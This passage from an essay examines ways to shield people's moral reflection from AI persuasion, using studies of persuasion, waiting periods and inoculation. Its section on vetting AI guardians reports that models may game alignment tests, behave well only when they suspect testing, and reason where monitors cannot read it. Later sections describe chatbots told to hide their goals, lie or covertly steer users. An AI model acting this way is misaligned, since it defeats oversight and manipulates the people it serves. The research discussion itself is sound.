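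He suggests that each debate cover one question, that advocates keep to the merits of the proposal, and that anyone with an interest in the outcome declare it. Under these rules the meat producers' association could take part openly, whereas a rule that admitted only trusted speakers might exclude it and its knowledge of farming.

### An AI opponent

A person reflecting alone could ask an AI to argue the other side. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that researchers at Oxford built for this purpose. They intend it for subjects such as abortion and immigration, which people often avoid discussing because they can lose friends over them.

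The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. An AI model then asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for her to correct. A separate model uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees, including that person's core values and the commitments they would not give up. A third model uses this profile to argue with the user. The researchers fix the profile in advance because AI models tend to flatter users and adopt their wording, which could gradually weaken the third model's opposition. Finally, other models report where the two sides agreed and differed, and assess how far the user acknowledged uncertainty and took the counterarguments seriously.

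The aim is to help her understand her own values and where they conflict with someone else's. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues reject movement toward the middle as a measure of success, since someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale may have reconsidered, become tired or simply deferred to the AI. They haven't yet tested whether CONSIDER achieves its aim. Sixteen experts who tried it in February 2026 helped identify risks, including that users might treat the conversation as a contest, harden their views, or come to prefer arguing with an AI to arguing with people.

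A more basic limitation is that the same model, Llama 3, summarizes the user's view, creates her opponent and analyses the result. If the model never learned a particular moral outlook, the user will not meet it at any stage, and the conversation may still feel balanced to her. The researchers list this among the risks. CONSIDER also cannot look anything up, so it could not find the thirty-nine missing inspection reports. A human opponent with something at stake would be more likely to notice what the model misses, but talking to one brings back the social consequences that CONSIDER was built to avoid.

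### How courts keep evidence from jurors

Courts combine opposing advocates with a judge who screens what jurors hear and see. In American federal courts, the judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. For example, the prosecution may want to show jurors photographs of a victim's body when nobody disputes how the victim died. The photographs add little proof and may make jurors so angry that they want to convict someone. Similarly, jurors who learn of a defendant's old conviction may decide that he deserves prison whether or not he committed this crime.

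This rule has several features that a protected environment could copy. The word "substantially" makes evidence harder to exclude, which limits the loss from mistaken exclusions. The judge can hear both lawyers argue about the photographs while the jury is out of the room. The judge considers how the evidence would influence jurors, rather than whether it supports the right verdict. A higher court can review the decision. A guardian that blocked a message could notify the sender, hear an objection and keep the message for someone else to review.

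Judges sometimes tell jurors to disregard something a witness has already said. Experiments with mock jurors have generally found that such instructions don't fully remove its effect. People who read a message with a warning attached are in a similar position, and the participants who distrusted AdviceAI but followed it anyway give another reason to doubt that warnings are enough. A guardian that expects a message to do serious harm therefore has a better case for blocking or delaying it than for labelling it. But wrongly blocking a message does more harm than wrongly labelling it, because participants can still read a labelled message and ignore the label.

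The courtroom is a weaker model when people disagree about what is relevant. A judge can call the photographs prejudicial because the law has already defined the question as whether this person committed this crime. The schoolteacher is still working out which questions to ask. The meat producers' association sees the story of the sow in the crate as an emotional appeal that distracts from the evidence on farm standards, but the charity considers the sow's suffering part of the evidence. A guardian that excluded the story as prejudicial would have decided part of the moral question for the teacher. It could more easily justify objecting to the timing, since the charity held the story back until her dog had died.

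### How far anyone can vet an AI guardian today

Christiano's argument requires a guardian that is as capable as the attacker and loyal to the reader. AI systems are already very capable, but nobody can yet verify their loyalty with much confidence. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that there were no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that when a model does well on alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training has merely taught it to game them.

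Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), one of the most detailed assessments of a company's models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Anthropic acknowledged that the models might be better at acting covertly and at noticing tests than it believed, and that they might misbehave only in circumstances its tests had missed. All three possibilities matter for a guardian. A guardian would pass the administrator's checks if it behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and one that was biased on a single moral subject could pass checks on every other subject.

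METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but they said that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

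Their reason for reassurance is a poor reason to trust a model as a guardian. A model that is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm may also be too weak to match a strong attacker. Making it strong enough to protect the schoolteacher would remove much of the reason for trusting it.

The guardian may also become harder to monitor. Until now, overseers have relied heavily on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic warns that this may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore working on tools that inspect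 a model's internal activity directly. The company already uses some of them to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

For now, an administrator could safely give an AI guardian only work that someone else can check, such as finding the missing inspection reports, counting how often a sender writes, or pointing out a false statement and its source. Deciding which moral arguments the schoolteacher may hear is much harder to check. METR and Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe, but a model that poses no such risk could still block most unfamiliar moral arguments. If a guardian let through early arguments against slavery in a test, that would reveal little about how it would treat an argument whose merits people have not yet recognized, because any current model has read enough history to know that the abolitionists were right.

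## Slowing down and delaying exposure

An administrator who cannot trust an AI guardian to judge moral arguments can still control when messages arrive and when participants act on them. Enforcing these limits requires only a clock, so no one has to read the messages. In the schoolteacher's case, the administrator could hold each of the charity's messages for a month before showing it to her. The administrator could also let her read each message as it arrives but require her to wait a month after the last one before giving away her inheritance, or let in only three messages a week. These measures rest on different assumptions about how persuasion works, so evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

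### What each measure assumes

Delaying a message helps when its force depends on when it arrives. The charity's system timed the story of the sow to reach her the week her dog died. A month's delay would spoil that timing and give the meat producers' association time to write a reply for her to read alongside the story. But a misleading choice of inspection reports would mislead her just as much a month later, and a sender who knows about the delay can write the message to suit the later date.

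The case for making people wait between hearing an argument and deciding depends on bad influences fading faster than good reasons. Suppose a sound argument and a manipulative one would each move a person's opinion 10 points on a 100-point scale, and 39% of either effect remains after a month. Her opinion will then be 3.9 points from where it started, whichever argument she heard. Waiting has moved her back toward her old opinion, which is a benefit only if that opinion was right. Waiting does more good if she uses the time to check the argument's claims or hear a reply.

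A cap makes sense if persuasion grows with the amount of material, or if people would resist more when they had time to examine each piece. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to a human debater's length and pace, it was less persuasive. This supports a cap but doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

### How strong AI persuasion is

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which covers three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The average version of the AI moved them 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed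 26.1 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

Newer models are also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

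Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models with 19,145 people on two American policies. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least. Telling the models to rely on information made no clear difference overall, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13. *Levers* had found the same instruction to be the most persuasive of eight. This conflict matters for a cap on facts, which will not do much against a model that persuades by other means.

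A conversation with an AI can also lead people to act within minutes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to open a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

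The methods that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Instructing the AI to inform people about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for the petition, but it produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies in the second experiment. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and raised signing mainly among people who did. A cap on information might therefore slow changes of opinion but leave people nearly as easy to push into acting on views they already hold. A wait before acting is better suited to preventing people from being pushed into action.

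In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that the laboratory results are impressive. In experiments published in *Nature*, for example, AI talked with voters before American, Canadian and Polish elections and had several times the effect of a typical political advertisement. But Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies, all of which paid people to sit through a conversation.

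A field experiment supports that doubt. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

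That is less reassuring for participants in a protected environment, who have come to discuss moral questions at length, than for someone who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes. The participants are closer to the group that had the open conversation, except that they would have many such conversations.

These experiments measured opinions on policies, preferences between candidates, signatures and donations, not moral values themselves. The schoolteacher could change her mind about the minimum wage because she learned something about employment, while still caring about the same things. Landes and colleagues did ask about moral dilemmas, but only minor ones and with no follow-up. Deeply held values may be harder to change than opinions on tuition fees, and may also be slower to change back.

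### How much remains later

Only some of the researchers followed up with their participants. In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these participants, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

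The same team had also compared AI with professional fundraisers by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and could detect neither effect.

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, comes closest to addressing a moral question. Its participants discussed legal kidney markets or free trade with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that used utilitarian, duty-based, emotional or narrative arguments. Every kind of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week. After seven weeks only the narrative arguments still had an effect, though the combined results still showed a change at eighteen weeks. Participants who vividly remembered the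 conversation had changed more, but remembering the argument accurately made no difference.

That last result is a problem for a waiting period. If people can keep believing a conclusion after forgetting the argument for it, the schoolteacher may end her month with a changed opinion but no memory of the argument she needs to check. An administrator could address this by saving every message and having her reread them all, alongside any replies, before she decides.

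In the long follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that AI's persuasive effect faded faster than that of slower human persuaders. AI kept 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept 5%. This also bears on why a cap might work, because psychologists generally expect opinions formed without much scrutiny to fade sooner. If AI's long, instant replies had persuaded people by leaving them no time to think, its effect should have faded faster.

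### What the follow-ups imply for a waiting period

How long a wait has to be depends on the shape of the decline. The simplest assumption is exponential decay, in which the effect loses the same proportion every month. If 39% remains after one month, the midpoint of the *Levers* range, then the share left after t months is

r(t) = 0.39ᵗ

Half the effect is gone in about three weeks, and 10% is left after about two and a half months. A three-month wait would remove nearly all of it.

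But the effect might instead fall quickly and then level off, in which case no wait removes the rest. A single follow-up cannot distinguish these possibilities, because any number of curves pass through 39% at one month. The ten-month result gives a second point. Two other curves fit both figures:

- Levelling off: r(t) = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.29ᵗ
- Slowing down: r(t) = 0.39 × t^(−0.445), from one month onward

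| Months since the conversation | Exponential | Levelling off | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| 3 | 6% | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 14% | 19% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 14% | 14% |
| 24 | about 0% | 14% | 9% |

Exponential decay looks wrong because it predicts that less than 1% of the effect should remain after five months, while even the bottom of the researchers' margin of error, 0.4 points out of 12.9, is about 3%. The comparison is rough, since the two figures come from different experiments with different models and issues. The choice between the remaining curves matters a great deal to an administrator, but making it would take repeated measurements of the same people. If the decline only slows down, about 5% would remain after ten years, whereas if it levels off, waiting longer than about four months would gain almost nothing.

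The averages also leave unclear how the lasting change is distributed. An average of 14% could mean that everyone keeps a seventh of the change, or that one person in seven keeps all of it and the others return to their old views. In the first case, a long wait brings nearly everyone's decision close to what it would have been had their views not changed. In the second, waiting does not help the people who keep the whole change, who most needed protection.

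The shape of the decline also determines what a cap can achieve. Suppose the schoolteacher has one persuasive conversation a month and the effects add up. With exponential decay, the total never exceeds about 1.6 times the effect of one fresh conversation. With one conversation a week, it approaches five times that effect, so a cap limits the total as well as the pace. But if 14% of each conversation's effect is permanent, seven conversations leave a lasting effect about as large as that of one fresh conversation, and the total keeps growing, so a cap only delays the result. Real effects cannot add up indefinitely on a 100-point scale, and Kalla's covert chatbot accomplished very little in eight weeks, but nobody has tested a series of open conversations over several years.

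What people hear during the wait may matter more than its length. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models, which were allowed to lie, could raise belief as well as lower it, and later corrections reversed the increase. Hearing the other side for a month should therefore protect the schoolteacher better than a month of silence. But conspiracy theories make factual claims, which a correction can rebut with a document or a date, and there may be no equivalent way to correct an argument about how much a pig's suffering matters.

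### When a distrusted message gains force

Besides fading too slowly, influence sometimes grows over time. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and other psychologists showed American soldiers a film about the Battle of Britain and found that some of their opinions had moved further after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and Walter Weiss later gave students identical articles attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources. The articles attributed to distrusted sources persuaded fewer students at first, but after four weeks the difference had disappeared.

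Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people forget the reason for distrust faster than they forget the message, or stop connecting the two. Suppose a message would move the schoolteacher 10 points, but a warning that its sender is unreliable takes away 8, leaving 2. A month later, 39% of the message's effect remains but only 10% of the warning's. She is now 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.1 points from her starting point, further than on the day she read the message, even though both influences have weakened.

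Several researchers failed to reproduce the effect in the 1970s, and some proposed abandoning the idea. Later experiments reproduced it under narrower conditions, and a 2004 meta-analysis by Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín broadly supported their results. The message has to be strong enough to persuade by itself, and the effect is more likely when people read the message before learning why they should distrust it.

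If a guardian lets a strong message through, adds a warning at the end, and makes the participant wait a month before acting, the delay could unintentionally give the warning time to wear off. Putting the warning before the message should help, and so should repeating it on the day of the decision.

The experiments with AI give less reason to expect a sleeper effect, in which a warning reduces a message's influence at first but loses its force over time. Unfortunately, this is because the warnings seem not to work even at first. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive, and people who distrusted AdviceAI still followed its advice.

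### Cooling-off periods

Lawmakers have long used waiting periods to protect people from decisions they might regret. An American who buys something from a door-to-door seller generally has three business days to cancel. The law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers about such rights and found that buyers seldom used them. Most buyers may have been satisfied, but cancelling also takes effort and means admitting a mistake, so the rule does little for someone who is still under the seller's influence or never gets around to cancelling.

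Waiting periods for guns have a better record. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied changes in American state laws and found fewer gun homicides where buyers had to wait, usually for a few days. The wait comes before the purchase, and the buyer has to return to complete the sale. A protected environment could also put the wait first. The schoolteacher would give her money away only if she confirmed her decision at the end of the month, instead of signing a pledge that she could later cancel.

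The two cases also differ in how long the effect lasts. A waiting period for guns mainly has to outlast a burst of anger or despair, which may pass in days. The changes of opinion in the AI experiments lasted for weeks or months, so most of the change would remain after a three-day wait. Short waits are suited to countering appeals to strong feeling, such as the sow's story in the week the dog died.

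Even then, the calmer judgment is not always the better one. Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel ran an experiment in which one player proposed how to divide some money, and if the responder rejected the offer, neither got anything. Responders who had to wait about ten minutes accepted far more of the low offers. Their anger may have given way to good sense, as an economist might say, or they may have been right that the offer was unfair and the wait made them readier to put up with it. Many people first objected to slavery or to factory farming because something horrified them. A rule of always waiting for horror to subside will tend to favour whatever people are used to.

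The donation experiment raises a similar problem. If everyone had waited four and a half months before deciding, Save the Children would probably have received almost none of the extra money that the AI raised, leaving less for the children it helps. A donor who had been tricked would be glad to have waited, but one who had learned a true fact about what a pound can buy, and then forgotten it, might not be.

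### How quickly people can change what they value

Waiting a few months may weaken a persuasive message's effect, but people may need much longer to change their values for good reasons. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) objects to the idea that AI could compress the long reflection into months. Torges distinguishes learning (reaching more accurate beliefs) from becoming (changing what one values and how one decides).

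AI can speed up learning enormously. It can produce arguments and evidence in parallel, and people can defer to its findings at once, even if understanding them takes longer. It can't speed up becoming in the same way, because hearing about a change of values does not bring it about. An AI might simulate the schoolteacher's future and report that after thirty years of thought she would care about insects as much as she now cares about dogs. She may believe the report and still feel nothing for insects. In Torges's own examples, an AI tells someone that with enough reflection they would want to maximize a particular crystalline structure, or would give up their wish for revenge. Hearing this doesn't make them value the crystals or stop wanting revenge.

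Torges also argues that people can't avoid the problem by asking for a prediction of what they will choose. If the prediction stays true after they hear it, either they would have made that choice anyway or the prediction caused it, so it doesn't help them decide. They could let an AI decide, but they would have to choose whether it acts on their present values or on the values they would come to have. If there are moral facts, AI could probably help people find them sooner. But people would still have to care about them, and Torges thinks this takes experience and practice "on the timescale of a human life".

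The argument is persuasive that a person has to go through an experience to be changed by it, but it is weaker on how long this takes. Some experiences are short. The birth of a child or one morning in a slaughterhouse can permanently change what somebody cares about. An AI that knew a person well might arrange in a month the encounters that would otherwise have taken her twenty years. The follow-up experiments give Torges some support, since most of the change from a quarter of an hour of conversation was gone within months. But those experiments measured opinions about policy, and the conversations were not designed to help anyone grow.

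A slow process gives an attacker time to gain participants' trust. Torges expects AI to help people change as a mentor, coach, friend or artist would, by encouraging, teaching and warning them, and says people will have to learn to tell whether such influence is serving or undermining them. Dai imagines an attacker that also works through friendship, for years if necessary. If the change Torges describes takes a lifetime, participants need protection from such an attacker for just as long. Capping the number of messages does little to protect them from a trusted companion that needs only a few to influence them.

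Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, by contrast, suggests that reflection might take only months. It proposes starting with a pause short enough for governments to accept. The country leading in AI might stop frontier development for one month, then extend the pause by another if its leaders decided they needed more time. Or it might convene delegates from every country and give them a month to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. They could adopt a temporary one and renegotiate it a year later. The essay accepts that the process could still take thousands of years if people insist on doing all the reflecting themselves rather than deferring to AI advisers. Torges would agree, so the disagreement is less about speed than about how much of the reflection people can hand over to AI.

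Deciding the length in stages means nobody has to know beforehand how long reflection takes, but it also gives persuaders a series of deadlines to aim at. If 39% of an effect remains after a month, a manipulative argument heard on the first day will have lost most of its influence by the vote, while one heard the evening before will have lost almost none. A persuader would therefore save the best material for the last few days. The convention would need a quiet period before each vote, though the figures from *Levers* suggest that even one lasting the whole month would leave more than a third of the effect in place.

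## Training people to resist persuasion instead

Delays and caps protect participants only while they are in place. An administrator could also prepare people to resist persuasion without them. The best-studied method is inoculation, which exposes people to persuasion that has been weakened or explained so that they resist stronger persuasion later.

### Beliefs nobody had questioned

The psychologist William McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, began with beliefs that almost everyone shares. He thought people avoid arguments against their beliefs, which leaves them confident but unpractised at defending those beliefs. He compared them to people raised in a germ-free environment.

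McGuire gave 168 students short essays on four health beliefs, including the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. Some essays attacked a belief, while others defended it by giving reasons for it or by stating and refuting two objections. Students then rated how far they agreed with each belief on a 15-point scale.

| What students read | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
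| Attack only | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons, then attack | 10.54 |
| Refutations, then attack using the same objections | 12.16 |
| Refutations, then attack using new objections | 9.96 |
| Both defences, then attack using new objections | 11.25 |

Students who read only supporting reasons and faced no attack were the most confident, at 13.48, but those who read the same material and then faced an attack were at only 10.54. Refutations gave almost complete protection against the objections they covered but none against new ones. In two earlier studies, where the attack came days later, refutations had also helped against new objections. McGuire suspected that people need time to find further reasons for a belief once they realize it is open to attack.

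*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated McGuire's first inoculation experiment with 679 Dutch students. The attacks on the students' beliefs came two to seven days after the defences. Agreement with the beliefs fell by 1.40 points among students who had read refutations of opposing arguments, 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons and 2.22 among those who had read neither. The result was weaker for one of the two beliefs, about the benefits of antibiotics, where refutations were not clearly better than no preparation.

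Inoculation may work in two ways. People who see objections to their belief learn that others may attack it, which gives them a reason to prepare. Seeing the objections refuted gives them answers and some practice in dealing with objections.

A protected environment could create the conditions McGuire described. If the schoolteacher spends a year among people who all agree about farm animals, she may leave with a firm view that she abandons at the first good objection. The experiments don't show that unchallenged beliefs are the weakest, because neither compared them with contested beliefs. McGuire also warned that his results might not extend to controversial subjects. Participants will challenge one another on many questions, so the danger is greatest for views the whole group shares.

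But people can resist an argument without judging it well. One of McGuire's four beliefs was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. Inoculation would have helped students hold on to that mistake. It could also have helped a slaveholder dismiss abolitionists' arguments, if someone had first shown him weak versions of them. An administrator who inoculates participants on a moral question has therefore already chosen which answer to protect.

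### Teaching people to recognize techniques

An administrator can stay more neutral by teaching people to recognize manipulative techniques, whatever conclusion those techniques are used to support. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five 90-second videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. In six experiments with 6,464 people, the videos improved recognition of the techniques in invented social media posts by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, and the ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones by a smaller 0.10 to 0.44.

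The researchers then showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they asked some viewers to name the technique in a single headline, and asked similar users who had not seen a video the same question. Across 22,632 answers, the viewers did slightly better, with an effect size of 0.09. This was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. If half the users would have answered correctly without seeing a video, the gain is four or five percentage points.

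Those viewers knew they were looking for a technique, but people usually have to notice manipulation without a prompt. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested the video about emotional language in four experiments, with 3,832 people scrolling through a simulated feed. The video clearly reduced sharing of manipulative posts only when every post in the feed was invented and designed around that one technique. The benefit disappeared when the feed included other techniques or used real posts.

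A video that teaches people to treat strong feeling as a warning sign also poses a problem for moral reflection. Suppose a charity sends a schoolteacher the story of a sow kept in a crate. The story is emotional whether the charity sends it honestly or waits until the week her dog dies. If she has learned the video's lesson, she may discount the story in both cases.

Training also wears off. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments with 11,759 participants that followed people for about a month. A text that prepared readers for a misleading petition about climate science had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The roughly 38% that remained is close to the share of GPT-4o's persuasive effect that lasted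 a month in the *Levers* experiments. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that training may fade about as fast as the persuasion it is meant to prevent.

Boosters helped when they refreshed people's memory of the lesson. Without a booster, the video on emotional language had an effect of 0.23 standard deviations after 29 days. A second video reviewing how the technique works raised that to 0.44, but when the second video only repeated the warning, the effect was 0.26. People who remembered more of the training also resisted persuasion better.

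*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes that people learn about AI by experiencing its failures, and cites a game in which players produce misinformation. In experiments by Maertens and colleagues, however, the game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. The effect of reading a text lasted longer, perhaps because the text dealt with a single claim while the game covered six techniques.

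### Better judgment or more distrust

Someone who rejects more manipulative messages after training may have become better at telling them from honest ones, or may just be rejecting more of everything. Suppose the schoolteacher reads 100 manipulative messages and 100 honest ones. Before training, she rejects 50 of the manipulative messages and 20 of the honest ones. Afterward, she rejects 70 of the manipulative messages. If she still rejects only 20 of the honest ones, her judgment has improved, but if she now rejects 38, she has mostly become more suspicious.

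Signal detection theory, which grew out of work with radar operators, separates the two changes with a measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(share of manipulative messages rejected) − z(share of honest messages rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The schoolteacher's d′ is 0.84 before training. It rises to 1.37 if she still rejects 20 honest messages, but stays at about 0.83 if she rejects 38.

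*Helping people spot misinformation*, by Stafford, describes a dispute over whether inoculation helps people tell true news from false or just makes them more sceptical of all news. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies and concluded that it only made people more sceptical. A separate group found the same pattern in new data a year later. Supporters of inoculation responded with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which combined 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. It found that inoculation made people better at telling true from false without making them more distrustful in general.

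Another meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, covered 42 studies and also supports the case for training. Training lowered people's ratings of misinformation's credibility by 0.36 standard deviations and raised their ratings of accurate information's credibility by 0.20. It had no significant effect on their willingness to share misinformation.

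Stafford now leans toward thinking that inoculation works, but notes that all 33 experiments came from its supporters' own research group and may share a flaw. For example, the false items might have been unrealistically easy to spot.

Training is harder to evaluate for moral arguments, because calculating d′ requires first deciding which messages are honest, and people who disagree about farm animals will disagree about that too. Someone trained to look for signs of manipulation may also repeat a filter's mistakes with unfamiliar moral arguments, and unlike a filter, she will keep no record of what she dismissed.

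### Warnings and lessons against chatbots

Telling people what an AI is trying to do helps them resist persuasion more than labeling its messages as AI-generated, which does little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The shift fell to 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal. The label probably had little effect because at least 98% of participants in every group recognized that they were talking to AI.

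An administrator often won't know a sender's instructions, but a general warning may be enough. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the chatbot's effect on participants' opinions by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

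The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. That is mildly reassuring, but every chatbot in these two studies was trying to persuade, and the researchers did not test whether people still accepted the chatbots' good arguments. A warning that halved the effect of sound and unsound arguments equally would make the schoolteacher harder to persuade but no better at telling them apart.

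*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared honest and dishonest requests. In the study, 274 people either watched a video on the history of AI or completed a tutorial in which they played a language model going through training. An AI then asked them to donate to Save the Children, dishonestly sought money for no stated cause, or recommended hotels. The tutorial cut the AI's odds of success by 42% overall, and success fell in all three situations, including the charity appeal. Among people who gave money, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the dishonest request, but this comparison involved few people.

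Warnings may be less effective when the AI persuades through what it chooses to show. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book. When an AI promoted certain titles, 61.2% chose a sponsored one, compared with 22.4% of those using a search engine. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect, and when the AI was told to hide its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected the steering. The schoolteacher was persuaded in a similar way, by the selection of a reassuring inspection report.

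Even where warnings work at first, the sleeper effect could undo them, and neither study of political warnings measured opinions later. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may grow used to such disclosures, and that a sender can lie about its purpose. They also kept the chatbot from learning which participants had seen the disclosure, but a real persuader could find out and change its approach.

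These experiments provide little evidence about moral views. The closest case is one of Orchinik and Rand's fifteen political questions, on whether more emphasis on traditional family ties would reduce the country's problems. Yet AI can clearly change moral judgments. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), a study of younger and older adults, found that over 30% reversed their answer to a moral dilemma after reading ChatGPT's counterarguments. Neither trust in AI nor experience with language models predicted who would do so, which suggests that familiarity with AI offers little protection by itself.

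*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes something closer to a covert attack. A chatbot posing as a neutral ethics coach discussed an immoral act with each user for about five minutes. It tried to move users who had rated the act as mildly wrong toward a harsher judgment, and those who had judged it harshly toward a milder one. It had instructions not to state which way it was pushing. Nobody appears to have tested whether a warning or training would protect people in such a conversation.

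### Whether help weakens judgment

An administrator who screens participants' messages or gives them an AI to think with may weaken abilities they will need later. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments, with 1,222 recruits, on what happens when AI help is removed. Some recruits could ask GPT-5 for answers during a session of 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers then took it away without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

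| Final three problems | Correct, after AI help | Correct, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because it excluded people who got too few early problems right, and AI help let some weak solvers pass that check. The second experiment screened people with a test they took without AI. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In that experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may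 have differed in other ways. The researchers also tested everyone immediately, so the drop may be brief, and some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI.

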